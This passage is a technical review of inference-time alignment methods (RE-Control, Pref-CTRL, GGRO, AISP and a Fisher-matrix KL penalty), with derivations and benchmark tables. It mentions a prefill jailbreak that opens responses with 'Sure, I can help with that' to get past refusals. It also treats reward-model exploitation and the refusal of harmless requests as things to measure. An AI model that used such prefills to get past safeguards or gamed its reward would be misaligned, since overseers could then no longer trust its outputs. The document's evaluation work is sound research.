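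On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts with the answers that people had preferred. RE-Control's win rate was 11.7% higher than a fixed steering vector's on Vicuna-7B and 9.7% higher on Falcon-7B. The fixed vector came from a linear regression of reward on hidden states, so the gap is evidence that adjusting the vector at each token helps. In a test of computing time on Vicuna-7B, RE-Control won 75% of comparisons after about 155 minutes, while controlled decoding, which scores several candidate tokens with the reward model at each step, won 62%. With 300 prompts, a 75% win rate has a margin of error of about five points, so the 13-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

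Kong and colleagues also report a higher average reward for RE-Control (6.21) than for two fine-tuning methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 6.09, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, scored 6.05. RE-Control thus beat other ways of guiding a single response, but they did not compare it with Best-of-N, so it is unclear whether sampling with the same amount of computation would have done better.

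### Pref-CTRL: learning values from preferences

RE-Control trains its value function on one score per response, although datasets such as HH-RLHF contain pairs of responses with a human preference between them. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, keep the same value network and the same gradient ascent but add two terms to the training loss. The first applies to the values at the ends of the preferred and rejected responses:

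$$-\log \sigma\left(V_{\text{preferred}} - V_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If both responses have the same value, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response's value is higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2. The second term is the squared difference between the value of the model's own response and that of the preferred response. It is meant to prevent over-optimisation.

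Unlike a KL penalty, this second term acts only while the value function is being fitted, and it doesn't measure how much steering changes the output. It may still make steering gentler, because drawing values together flattens the value function, so the same number of steps moves the hidden state less. Ashrafi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The Pref-CTRL paper compares its method with its own run of RE-Control on two models and two datasets, using three language models as judges and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. Pref-CTRL had the higher win rate in all twelve comparisons, but eight of the gains were one percentage point or less. The largest gain was from 66.8% to 73.5%, for Vicuna-7B on SHP with a Llama judge. With the GPT judge, the win rate rose from 53.5% to 53.7%, or two responses in a thousand. The average reward rose in all four settings, by between 0.05 and 0.20.

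The two new terms seem to work well only together. With the preference term alone, Vicuna-7B's win rate on HH-RLHF fell from 85.4% to 82.5% with the DeepSeek judge, which Ashrafi and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation. With the squared-difference term alone, the average reward on SHP was −2.88, below RE-Control's −2.65, but with both terms it was −2.45. On two datasets not used in training, the full method gained about two points over RE-Control in every test.

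Ashrafi and colleagues also compared Pref-CTRL with Best-of-N on HH-RLHF, using the 8-billion-parameter model Hermes 3. Pref-CTRL's win rates with the three judges were 85.7%, 84.3% and 73.6%, against 85.3%, 78.9% and 72.1% for Best-of-N. Most of the advantage comes from the DeepSeek judge. They also don't give the value of N, and Best-of-4 would be much easier to beat than Best-of-256. Steering compares less favorably with DPO in their results than in those of Kong and colleagues, with DPO beating RE-Control in eleven of the twelve win-rate comparisons.

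### GGRO: changing tokens at uncertain positions

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) introduces GGRO, which uses the gradient of an existing reward model and doesn't train a value function. GGRO inserts tokens into the response instead of editing hidden states, and the language model then continues from the altered text as usual.

GGRO chooses the positions by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

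$$H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. If the model is certain, the entropy is zero. With natural logarithms, GGRO's usual threshold of 1.5 corresponds to a choice among about 4.5 equally likely tokens. Lin and Zhang rely on earlier findings that errors and unsafe turns tend to occur where the model is uncertain.

The model first writes greedily, always taking the likeliest token, until the entropy crosses the threshold. This gives one segment. The reward model scores it, and a backward pass through the reward model estimates how the score would change if a different token stood at the start of the segment. GGRO takes the most promising token, called a nudging token, and lets the model write the segment again from there. It repeats this up to eight times, keeps the version with the highest reward, and moves on to the next segment.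 (The published formula has a minus sign that would select the token expected to lower the reward most, but the description makes clear that the opposite is intended.)

Reward models are trained on complete responses, so their scores for segments could be unreliable. Lin and Zhang cite earlier work in which the scores of segments cut at high-entropy positions correlated strongly with the final reward. GGRO also needs a reward model with a usable gradient, which excludes unit tests and most other black-box evaluators.

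GGRO does not directly limit the divergence from the reference model. Forcing a token with reference probability $p$ adds $\log(1/p)$ to the divergence at that position. This can be small when the model is uncertain, as when choosing one of five equally likely tokens adds 1.6 nats. But GGRO draws its nudging token from the 25 that the reward gradient ranks highest, and these may have low probability under the language model. A token with probability 0.001 adds 6.9 nats.

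Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with Best-of-64 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The safety test uses harmful requests followed by a response that already begins "Sure, I can help with that", a known way to get around a model's refusals.

| Measure | Unmodified model | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
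| Helpfulness score from Gemini | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 84.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder questions in many fields | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

GGRO's clear gain is in safety, though it also refuses more harmless requests. When a response is already heading towards compliance, few of the samples are refusals, so Best-of-N rarely has one to select. PPLM's topic results showed the same pattern. GGRO's other gains are small. The 1.5-point gain on MMLU-Pro is about three of the test's 210 questions, and the ARC-Challenge test has only 100 questions. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GGRO again allowed fewer attacks to succeed than Best-of-64 (59.4% against 65.9%), but only matched it on helpfulness and ARC-Challenge.

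Without the gradient, GGRO becomes Best-of-N applied to segments. In an ablation, removing the gradient raised successful attacks from 26% to 38% but lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro only from 54.0% to 52.9%. For reasoning, most of the improvement over the unmodified model therefore comes from scoring and selecting segments, while the gradient matters much more when good segments are rare.

GGRO's running time depends on the length of the response. For 100 MMLU-Pro questions, GGRO took 367 minutes and Best-of-64 took 1,293. On short helpfulness answers, GGRO was slower, taking 252 minutes compared with 201 for Best-of-64.

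Lin and Zhang also claim that GGRO resists reward exploitation. Their evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, where accuracy measures quality independently of the reward model. As they increased N from 2 to 48, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of attempts per segment from 1 to 8, and its reward levelled off.

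GGRO may have achieved this result simply by optimising the reward less, rather than by searching more safely. Comparing accuracy at equal reward, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did for reinforcement learning and Best-of-N, would show whether GGRO's search is safer. If it isn't, stopping Best-of-N at a smaller N would protect against exploitation equally well. More attempts per segment might also cause the same decline in GGRO, as more updates did in RE-Control.

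### Steering less often, or with a fixed vector

GGRO can achieve most of its effect with a small number of well-placed interventions. At its usual threshold, nudging tokens made up 9.7% of the response in the safety test. Raising the threshold to 2.0 reduced their share to 6.3%, but successful attacks rose from 26% to 38%. Lowering it to 0.5 increased their share to 16.2% but prevented hardly any more attacks.

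Sparse junction steering, a 2026 method, also limits how often the model is steered but not how far each step moves it. A KL penalty applies to the sum of the token-level divergences, which can be large even when few tokens are steered. In a 200-token response, steering 20 positions by 0.5 nats each gives a total of 10 nats, while steering all 200 by 0.02 nats each gives 4. Steering fewer tokens saves computation and protects the places where the model was already doing well, but the remaining steps can still be large enough to spoil the text, so a limit on frequency could be combined with a penalty on size.

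Amortized Latent Steering (2025) also saves computation. It replaces the optimisation for each query with a single precomputed vector, so steering adds almost no computation to ordinary generation. But the vector cannot adapt to the prompt or to the text so far, and RE-Control's lead over a fixed regression vector suggests that this can lower response quality. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how similar the queries are, since one direction is more likely to suit a series of arithmetic problems than a mixture of unrelated requests.

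## AISP: searching for steering vectors by importance sampling

Kanai and colleagues, mainly at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, developed AISP (adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits). It adds random noise to the pre-logit states, scores the resulting responses, and shifts the noise towards the samples that scored well. It needs neither the trained value function that RE-Control uses nor the differentiable reward model that GGRO uses. The evaluator only has to return a number, so it could be a set of unit tests.

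The method comes from robotics. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car aggressively around a dirt track. Their controller simulated a thousand or more noisy sequences of steering and throttle commands and averaged them, giving more weight to those that led to good driving. In AISP, the language model replaces the car, and the commands are vectors added to $h_t$.

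### One step of the search

AISP keeps one vector $u_t$ for each position, which starts at zero. In each step it draws K noise sequences. A noise sequence has one vector $v_t$ per position, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $u_t$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. For each sequence, the model generates a response by adding $v_t$ to $h_t$ and always taking the token with the highest logit, so the noise alone determines the response. Kanai and colleagues found that sampling the tokens as well made AISP work worse.

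The evaluator then scores the K complete responses. If rollout $i$ has reward $R_i$, its weight is

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{R_i}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t \cdot v_t^i\right)$$

scaled so that the weights sum to one. The new mean is the weighted average of the noise, $u_t \leftarrow \sum_i w_i v_t^i$. After S steps, AISP returns the highest-scoring response from the whole search.

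The second term in the exponent corrects for drawing samples from noise that is no longer zero-mean. AISP's target has the same form as $q^*$, but it is a distribution over noise sequences, obtained by reweighting zero-mean noise by $e^{R/\lambda}$. After the first step, AISP draws noise centred on $u$, which produces too many sequences that point along $u$. Importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another, compensates by multiplying each sample's weight by its probability under zero-mean noise divided by its probability under the noise centred on $u$. Both distributions are normal, so this ratio is $e^{-u \cdot v/\sigma^2}$ times a constant that cancels.

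In a small example, there is one position and the steering vector is a single number. Earlier steps have moved the mean to $u = 0.4$, with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Three rollouts receive rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Noise $v$ | Reward | Reward/λ | Correction | Weight | Weight without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 | 4 | −0.96 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −0.40 | 18% | 12% |
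| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.24 | 5% | 2% |

The new mean is 0.77 × 1.2 + 0.18 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.3, or about 1.00. Without the correction it would be 1.09, so the correction moves the mean slightly back towards zero.

A real noise sequence is much larger. For a 128-token response from Llama-3-8B, it has 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 numbers, and all of them share one weight. That weight doesn't identify which part of the noise raised the reward, so AISP has to average over many rollouts to cancel the rest.

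### Best-of-N as a limiting case

The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more weight the best rollout gets in the average. Kanai and colleagues prove that with a single step and $\lambda$ approaching zero, AISP becomes Best-of-N. The new mean is then the best rollout's noise sequence, and decoding with it reproduces that rollout's response. The candidates in this version of Best-of-N come from greedy decoding under noise, whereas ordinary Best-of-N samples from the model's token probabilities.

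Kanai and colleagues also ran this noise-based Best-of-N as a baseline, with 1,024 candidates and no updates to the mean. It scored higher than ordinary Best-of-N in seven of twelve settings and lower in five. Noise is therefore about as good a source of candidates as ordinary sampling, and any further advantage of AISP must come from updating the mean.

### A Euclidean penalty in disguise

AISP's objective is the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times a KL divergence, which looks like the objective from the first section. But this KL compares two noise distributions. Let $q$ be the noise with mean $u$ and $p$ the noise with mean zero. At one position, the log-ratio of their densities is

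$$\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = \frac{\|v\|^2 - \|v-u\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\,u\cdot v - \|u\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Under $q$ the average of $v$ is $u$, so the average of this expression is $\|u\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Summing over positions gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t \|u_t\|^2$$

This is the squared Euclidean length of the steering vectors, up to a constant. It includes neither the output head $W$ nor the token probabilities. Kong and colleagues use the same squared length in RE-Control's objective. In both methods, a vector's length is a poor guide to its effect on the text.

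The noise KL is still an upper bound on the KL divergence between the response distributions under $q$ and $p$, because the noise determines the response. But the bound can be extremely loose. With $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, a noise sequence for 128 tokens of Llama-3-8B has a Euclidean norm of about 512. If one rollout took all the weight in the first step, the noise KL would jump from zero to about 262,000 nats. By comparison, a model that always wrote one particular 128-token response, whose tokens average 1 nat of surprisal each, would have a sequence-level KL of 128 nats.

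Even a tight bound would limit the distance from the wrong reference. At $u = 0$, AISP is a greedy decoder with added noise, which doesn't reproduce the model's own sampling distribution. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, so their logits differ by about 0.41. The noise changes this difference by a random amount that depends on how far apart the two tokens' rows in $W$ are. At $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and a distance of 1 between the rows, AISP picks the less likely token 28% of the time. At a distance of 0.2, it picks that token about 0.2% of the time. If two near-synonyms have similar rows in $W$, AISP would therefore almost always pick the likelier one, even if the model itself would choose between them almost at random.

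At each position of a response generated with AISP, Kanai and colleagues kept the preceding text fixed and checked whether the noise $v_t$ changed the most likely token. In the early steps, it did so at about 10% of positions, or roughly 13 tokens in a 128-token response. The share rose in later steps as the means grew. The search therefore starts close to the model's greedy output and gradually moves towards less likely text.

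### How α loosens the penalty

With the full correction term, AISP would hardly work on responses of this size. In the Llama-3-8B example, $u$ would have a length between about 90 and 512 after the first step, depending on how evenly the weights were spread. In the second step, the correction terms would then vary across rollouts with a standard deviation between about 130 and 720, while one extra point of reward adds only 3.3 to the exponent at $\lambda = 0.3$. Nearly all the weight would go to the rollout whose noise pointed most strongly back towards zero, regardless of its reward.

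Kanai and colleagues avoid this with a technique from the car controller. They move the centre of the reference noise from zero to $\alpha u$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. This multiplies the correction term by $1 - \alpha$. They selected values of $\alpha$ between 0.999 and 0.99999, so the correction shrinks by a factor of at least 1,000. In the example with three rollouts, the new mean would be 1.09, the same as without any correction.

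This also changes what the penalty limits. As Williams and colleagues explain, $\alpha = 0$ pulls the controls back to zero, while $\alpha = 1$ only penalises departures from the previous plan, which keeps a car's movements smooth. With $\alpha$ close to 1, AISP's penalty therefore limits the size of each step much more than the total distance from the reference model. If every step reached its target distribution exactly, 32 steps at $\alpha = 1$ would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{32R/\lambda}$, the same as a single step with a penalty weight of $\lambda/32$. This calculation is rough because AISP keeps only the mean of each target, but it shows that the nominal $\lambda$ is a poor measure of how far the search can go.

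Kanai and colleagues describe the KL term as an anchor to the base model that mitigates reward hacking, but the term is weak at the settings they chose. They recommend a larger $\lambda$ and a smaller $\alpha$ when the reward model is unreliable. However, they tuned both settings for the highest reward on ten training prompts, which will favour a weak penalty even if the reward model is wrong.

### One vector per position, whatever the text

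RE-Control calculates its vector from the current hidden state, so different texts get different vectors. AISP adds the same vector, $u_{40}$, at position 40 whether the text is starting a list or in the middle of a sentence. Noise that helped one rollout at position 40 may be useless to another that has reached a different point in its text, but AISP averages the noise from both.

The car controller carries out only the first command of its plan, observes the car's new position, and plans again from there. It also centres under one percent of its samples on zero, so that it can recover if a disturbance makes the old plan useless. AISP drops both features. Kanai and colleagues keep the whole response open to change until the end because fixing the early tokens would reduce the variety of responses. AISP has no samples centred on zero after the first step, so a mean that has drifted towards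 low-reward responses affects every later rollout. AISP still returns the best response found across all steps, but the remaining samples may be wasted.

Averaging also causes a problem when there are several good responses. In the earlier toy case, "yes thanks" and "no sorry" are equally good, so half of the ideal noise distribution points towards "yes" and half towards "no", and its mean is zero. AISP would therefore never leave the starting point with unlimited samples, but with only a few, a chance majority on one side can move it that way, and most later rollouts then fall on that side too. Kanai and colleagues list the single normal distribution as a limitation and point to versions of the control method that handle several peaks.

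No experiment isolates how much performance AISP loses by not adapting its vectors to the text generated so far. The closest evidence is RE-Control's lead over a fixed vector, but that vector was the same for every prompt and every position. AISP fits its vectors to the prompt. As they grow relative to the noise, the rollouts should become more alike, so position 40 should more often have the same text before it.

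### Rewards at an equal number of samples

Kanai and colleagues tested AISP on 1,000 prompts each from SHP and HH-RLHF, with responses of up to 128 tokens. AISP used 32 rollouts in each of 32 steps and was compared with Best-of-N at N = 1,024. Two reward models, UltraRM and Eurus, guided the search. The other baselines were RE-Control and ARGS, which adds a weighted reward-model score to the logits of candidate tokens before choosing the next one. Higher (less negative) rewards are better.

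| Data, model, guiding reward model | Best-of-N | Best-of-N with noise | AISP | RE-Control | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Llama-3-8B, UltraRM | −2.38 | −2.30 | −1.39 | −9.28 | −3.94 |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B, UltraRM | −1.78 | −1.94 | −1.46 | −5.67 | −11.97 |
| SHP, Gemma3-4B, UltraRM | −3.43 | −3.29 | −2.39 | −9.97 | −7.08 |
| SHP, Llama-3-8B, Eurus | −6.42 | −7.22 | −6.17 | −9.62 | −11.91 |
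| SHP, Vicuna-7B, Eurus | −3.83 | −4.09 | −3.72 | −5.24 | −12.67 |
| SHP, Gemma3-4B, Eurus | −6.45 | −6.30 | −5.78 | −10.1 | −14.1 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3-8B, UltraRM | −2.62 | −2.60 | −2.45 | −7.54 | −9.27 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B, UltraRM | −3.08 | −3.02 | −2.86 | −4.43 | −11.53 |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma3-4B, UltraRM | −2.60 | −2.35 | −2.18 | −9.00 | −11.11 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3-8B, Eurus | −5.02 | −4.91 | −4.96 | −11.28 | −10.50 |
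| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B, Eurus | −3.71 | −3.77 | −3.65 | −10.24 | −11.46 |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma3-4B, Eurus | −4.82 | −4.84 | −4.80 | −10.81 | −11.74 |

AISP scored higher than ordinary Best-of-N in all twelve settings. Noise-based Best-of-N beat AISP once, on HH-RLHF with Llama-3-8B and Eurus, but the 0.05 difference is within the variation between runs. AISP's average gain over ordinary Best-of-N was 0.56 on SHP and 0.16 on HH-RLHF. Kanai and colleagues describe the largest improvements as about 40%, but a percentage means little here because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary.

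The Eurus rows are a harder test than the others because Kanai and colleagues scored all final responses with UltraRM, including those that AISP had found by optimising for Eurus's reward. The average gain over ordinary Best-of-N is 0.53 when UltraRM both guides the search and scores the result, and 0.20 when Eurus guides the search. Some of the extra reward therefore carries over to a second reward model, but the headline result of −1.39 against −2.38 comes from a setting where the same reward model guided the search and scored the responses.

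RE-Control generates one response per prompt, while AISP picks the best of 1,024, so RE-Control's low scores don't show that feedback is useless. A fairer test would sample as many responses from RE-Control and keep the best one. Kanai and colleagues attribute ARGS's results to reward models that were trained on complete responses and so score single tokens inaccurately.

At half the budget, with 16 steps of 32 rollouts against N = 512, AISP scored higher than Best-of-N in seven settings, by up to 0.51, tied in two and scored lower in three. This fits the reward curves, in which AISP starts below Best-of-N and overtakes it in later steps. But Best-of-N did surprisingly badly in this experiment. On SHP with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM, its reward fell from −2.38 at the full budget to −3.81, although halving N should lower it by only about 0.2 standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed.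 The two experiments probably differ in something besides the number of samples, so only comparisons within each experiment are reliable.

Results on tasks with checkable answers give some evidence that the gains are real. With Llama-3-8B and 1,024 samples, AISP solved 41.4% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and Best-of-N solved 34.1%, a difference of about 12 problems. With responses of up to 1,024 tokens, the scores were 43.9% and 39.0%. On GSM8K, AISP reached 67.5% and Best-of-N 66.0%.

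### A second test by other researchers

Entesari and colleagues ran AISP themselves, with a different reward model and responses of up to 512 tokens. On SHP, it again beat Best-of-N on all four models they tried, by 1.29 on Llama-3-8B and by between 0.17 and 0.39 on the others.

AISP did less well on the programming test, which used 120 problems from MBPP+ and took the share of unit tests passed as the reward. The table gives each model's better result from the two values of $\lambda$ tried.

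| Model | Best-of-N | AISP |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.3% | 70.8% |

Tied scores may explain part of this. If all rollouts in a step pass the same number of tests, they get nearly equal weights, and the new mean is the old one plus averaged noise. The search then drifts at random instead of moving toward higher reward. On HumanEval, AISP had used a reward model, which rarely gives two different programs exactly the same score.

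On SHP with LFM2.5-1.2B, the average reward of AISP's rollouts fell in the later steps, which Entesari and colleagues consider consistent with oversteering. Kanai and colleagues had seen it rise throughout on Llama-3-8B. The decline may come from noise accumulating in the steering vectors, whose final length averaged 2,632 over 100 prompts. With 2,048 numbers per hidden state, one noise sequence for 512 positions has a length of about 724 at $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, and the sum of 16 independent ones has a length of about 2,900. The final vectors are therefore almost as long as if AISP had added one rollout's entire noise in each of its 16 steps, so much of their length is probably noise unrelated to the reward.

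### Settings and running time

Kanai and colleagues varied one setting at a time on 100 SHP prompts with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM. AISP beat Best-of-N at every $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.7. But at small values, the average reward of the rollouts didn't rise from step to step, so AISP was selecting good responses without improving the distribution they came from. Even at $\lambda = 0.3$, a rollout that scores one point higher than another gets 28 times the weight. With a smaller $\lambda$, a single rollout can determine the whole update, which then includes that rollout's irrelevant noise.

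The best noise level $\sigma$ was around 0.5. With less noise, the candidates were too similar and rewards levelled off early. With more, rewards became somewhat unstable. Rewards generally rose with $\alpha$ over the tested range of 0.5 to 0.9999, as expected from the size of the correction term.

The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the reward. The selected values were between 0.3 and 0.7 for UltraRM and between 60 and 480 for Eurus. Switching to a new reward model therefore means finding a new $\lambda$, though it requires no training.

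Updating the vectors takes almost no time. On one A100 GPU, a step with 32 rollouts of 128 tokens took 7.75 seconds, while drawing 32 samples for Best-of-N took 7.68. At that rate, a full search of 32 steps takes about four minutes per prompt. Best-of-N with 1,024 samples takes about as long on the same GPU, but unlike AISP, it can generate all its samples at once across several GPUs.

AISP can make up for this when there are many prompts to process, by running a few rollouts for each of several prompts at once. With a budget of 128 samples per prompt, this batched version could beat Best-of-N as long as each prompt got at least four rollouts per step. In a timing test with 32 samples per prompt, the batched version took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for Best-of-N, because each batch had to wait for its longest prompt. Sorting the prompts by length cut the time to 7.38 seconds.

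## Deriving the Fisher penalty from KL divergence

RE-Control and AISP both measure a steering vector by its squared length, which is a poor measure of how much the vector affects the text. Entesari and colleagues derive a better measure from the KL divergence and use it in their method, MISVO (Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization). Their measure is also quadratic in the steering vector, but it weights each direction by how much moving the hidden state in that direction changes the next-token probabilities. Like RE-Control and AISP, MISVO adds its vectors just before the output head.

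### The exact KL divergence for one token

Suppose the text so far is fixed, so there is one pre-logit state and one set of reference logits $z$. A steering vector $u$ changes the logits by $\delta = Wu$. Let

$$A(z) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

be the logarithm of the total by which softmax divides. The log-probability of token $i$ is $z_i - A(z)$ without steering and $z_i + \delta_i - A(z+\delta)$ with it. The token-level KL is the average difference between the two under the steered probabilities $p_u$:

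$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p_{u,i}\,\delta_i - \big(A(z+\delta) - A(z)\big)$$

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) identifies this as a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function (here $A$) and one of its tangents.

In a small example, the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the pre-logit state has two dimensions. The tokens' rows in the output head are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Adding $u = (1,0)$ to the state therefore raises the second token's logit by 1, and adding $u = (0,1)$ raises the third token's logit by 1.

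With $u = (1,0)$, the second token's weight rises from 0.09 to $0.09e \approx 0.245$. The weights now add up to 1.155, so the token's probability is about 21.2% and the KL divergence is $0.212 - \log 1.155$, or about 0.068. With $u = (0,1)$, the third token's probability rises from 1% to 2.7%, and the KL divergence is only about 0.010. The two vectors have the same length, but the first produces about seven times as much KL divergence as the second.

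The exact formula is easy to use for one token. For whole responses, estimates of the exact gradient are noisy, which makes a quadratic approximation attractive. The search can also compute the approximation's matrix once, from the unsteered model, and reuse it as the vectors change.

### Expanding it to a quadratic

To derive the approximation, apply the vector gradually. Let $p_\tau$ be the distribution with logits $z + \tau\delta$, where $\tau$ goes from 0 (no steering) to 1 (the full vector). The derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(p_\tau \,\|\, p)$ with respect to $\tau$ is $\tau$ times the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. Integrating gives the exact divergence:

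$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p) = \int_0^1 \tau\, \mathrm{Var}_{p_\tau}(\delta)\, d\tau$$

For a small push, the probabilities hardly change along the way, so the variance stays close to its starting value. The integral of $\tau$ from 0 to 1 is ½, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\,\delta$$

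The matrix in the middle has $p_i(1-p_i)$ on its diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere. Substituting $\delta = Wu$ turns this into a cost for the steering vector itself:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top F u, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix. In the example it is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0819 & -0.0009 \\ -0.0009 & 0.0099 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the quadratic cost is about 0.041 for (1,0) and 0.005 for (0,1). Both are too low, since the exact values are 0.068 and 0.010, but their ratio is roughly right. A squared-length penalty would charge the two vectors the same.

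Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives the same quadratic term. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives the corresponding integral for the reverse direction, where the weight on the variance is $1-\tau$ instead of $\tau$. Both weights integrate to ½, so the two divergences differ only in their higher-order terms.

### Which changes cost something

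Entesari and colleagues point out that the variance formula is exact for the quadratic:

$$u^\top F u = \sum_i p_i \delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i \delta_i\Big)^2$$

If steering raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. The logit changes have zero variance, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is also close to zero if the logits of all the likely tokens change by the same amount and only those of unlikely tokens change differently.

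Another way to write the variance is as a sum over pairs of tokens:

$$u^\top F u = \sum_{i<j} p_i p_j (\delta_i - \delta_j)^2$$

This form comes from *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), which uses the example "She poured the milk into the ___". If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%, raising one logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives a quadratic penalty of 0.02. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely words gives a penalty close to zero.

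Wang and colleagues describe the same matrix as the covariance of the output head's rows, weighted by the current token probabilities. The penalty is large along directions in which the rows of the likely tokens differ. Because a few tokens usually have most of the probability, most of the penalty is concentrated in a small number of directions. At a middle layer, the matrix also has to account for the layers between that layer and the output head.

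Xu tested how poorly simpler measures of distance can predict KL divergence. An output head amplifies some directions of the hidden state more than others. Xu changed the final hidden state within the 5% of directions that the head amplifies least, and compared the results with random changes of the same length. In ten open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, these changes moved the logits less than the random ones, but their average KL divergence was several times larger. Changes involving the two most likely tokens accounted for 85% to 99% of the excess. Evidently the head separates likely tokens partly along directions that have little effect on the logits across the whole vocabulary.

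Results for individual texts varied widely around the average, however. Depending on the model, the weakly amplified directions produced a larger KL divergence than random changes in only 47% to 68% of texts, and a minority of texts contributed most of the excess loss. So which directions produce a large KL divergence depends on the context, and neither the length of the vector nor the distance the logits move can account for this.

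### Where the approximation fails

The approximation works worst for large pushes towards rare tokens. The next table shows pushes of different sizes applied to the third token in the three-token example, which has a reference probability of 1%.

| Steering vector | New probability | Exact KL | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −4) | 0.02% | 0.009 | 0.079 |
| (0, 1) | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.005 |
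| (0, 2) | 6.9% | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| (0, 4) | 36% | 0.99 | 0.079 |
| (0, 6) | 80% | 3.20 | 0.18 |
| (0, 10) | 99.6% | 4.56 | 0.50 |
| (0, 40) | 100% | 4.61 | 7.92 |

At (0,4), the exact divergence is more than 12 times the quadratic cost. The variance of the logit changes starts at 0.16 because the token whose logit changes is so unlikely. By the end, that token has over a third of the probability and the variance has reached 3.7, but the quadratic cost still uses the starting value. The quadratic cost is also the same for opposite vectors, while the exact divergence is not. Lowering the rare token's logit by 4 has little effect because the model almost never chose that token, but raising it by 4 creates over 100 times as much divergence.

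This weakness matters for a penalty meant to limit reward exploitation, because the highest-scoring responses a search finds may be ones that the reference model almost never writes. The approximation can also fail badly where the model is nearly certain of the next token. If one token has a probability of 99.9%, the quadratic penalty for raising any other token's logit by 5 is below 0.013 nats. But forcing the model to choose any particular one of those other tokens produces a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats.

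The search follows the gradient of the penalty, and the exact KL and the quadratic differ even more in their gradients. At (0,4), the gradient pulling the third token's logit back is 0.92 for the exact KL and 0.04 for the quadratic. At (0,10), the quadratic has the larger gradient, 0.099 compared with 0.045. Once the token is nearly certain, raising its logit further barely changes the distribution, so the gradient of the exact KL is close to zero. The quadratic's gradient keeps increasing as the vector grows. The quadratic may therefore let the search reach a rare token with too little penalty, but it still discourages unlimited growth.

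*Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) shows that the error of this approximation is at most about 0.032 times the cube of the range of the logit changes, meaning the largest change minus the smallest. For $u = (1,0)$, the bound is 0.032 and the actual error is 0.027, so the bound can be tight. For $u = (0,4)$, the bound is about 2.1, far more than the quadratic cost. With a real vocabulary, the tokens with the largest and smallest logit changes set the range even if neither is likely, so the bound will often be loose.

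The quadratic can be larger or smaller than the KL divergence. Entesari and colleagues prove that both are at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\|Wu\|^2$, half the squared distance that the logits move. A penalty equal to this bound would never be smaller than the KL divergence, but it would count every token equally and lose the probability weights that make the Fisher matrix useful. In the example, the penalty would be 8 for both (4,0) and (0,4).

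### From one token to a whole response

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between steered and reference probabilities is therefore a sum with one term per position. Averaging each term over what the steered model writes gives the chain rule for sequence-level KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_u}\big[\mathrm{KL}_t(y_{<t})\big]$$

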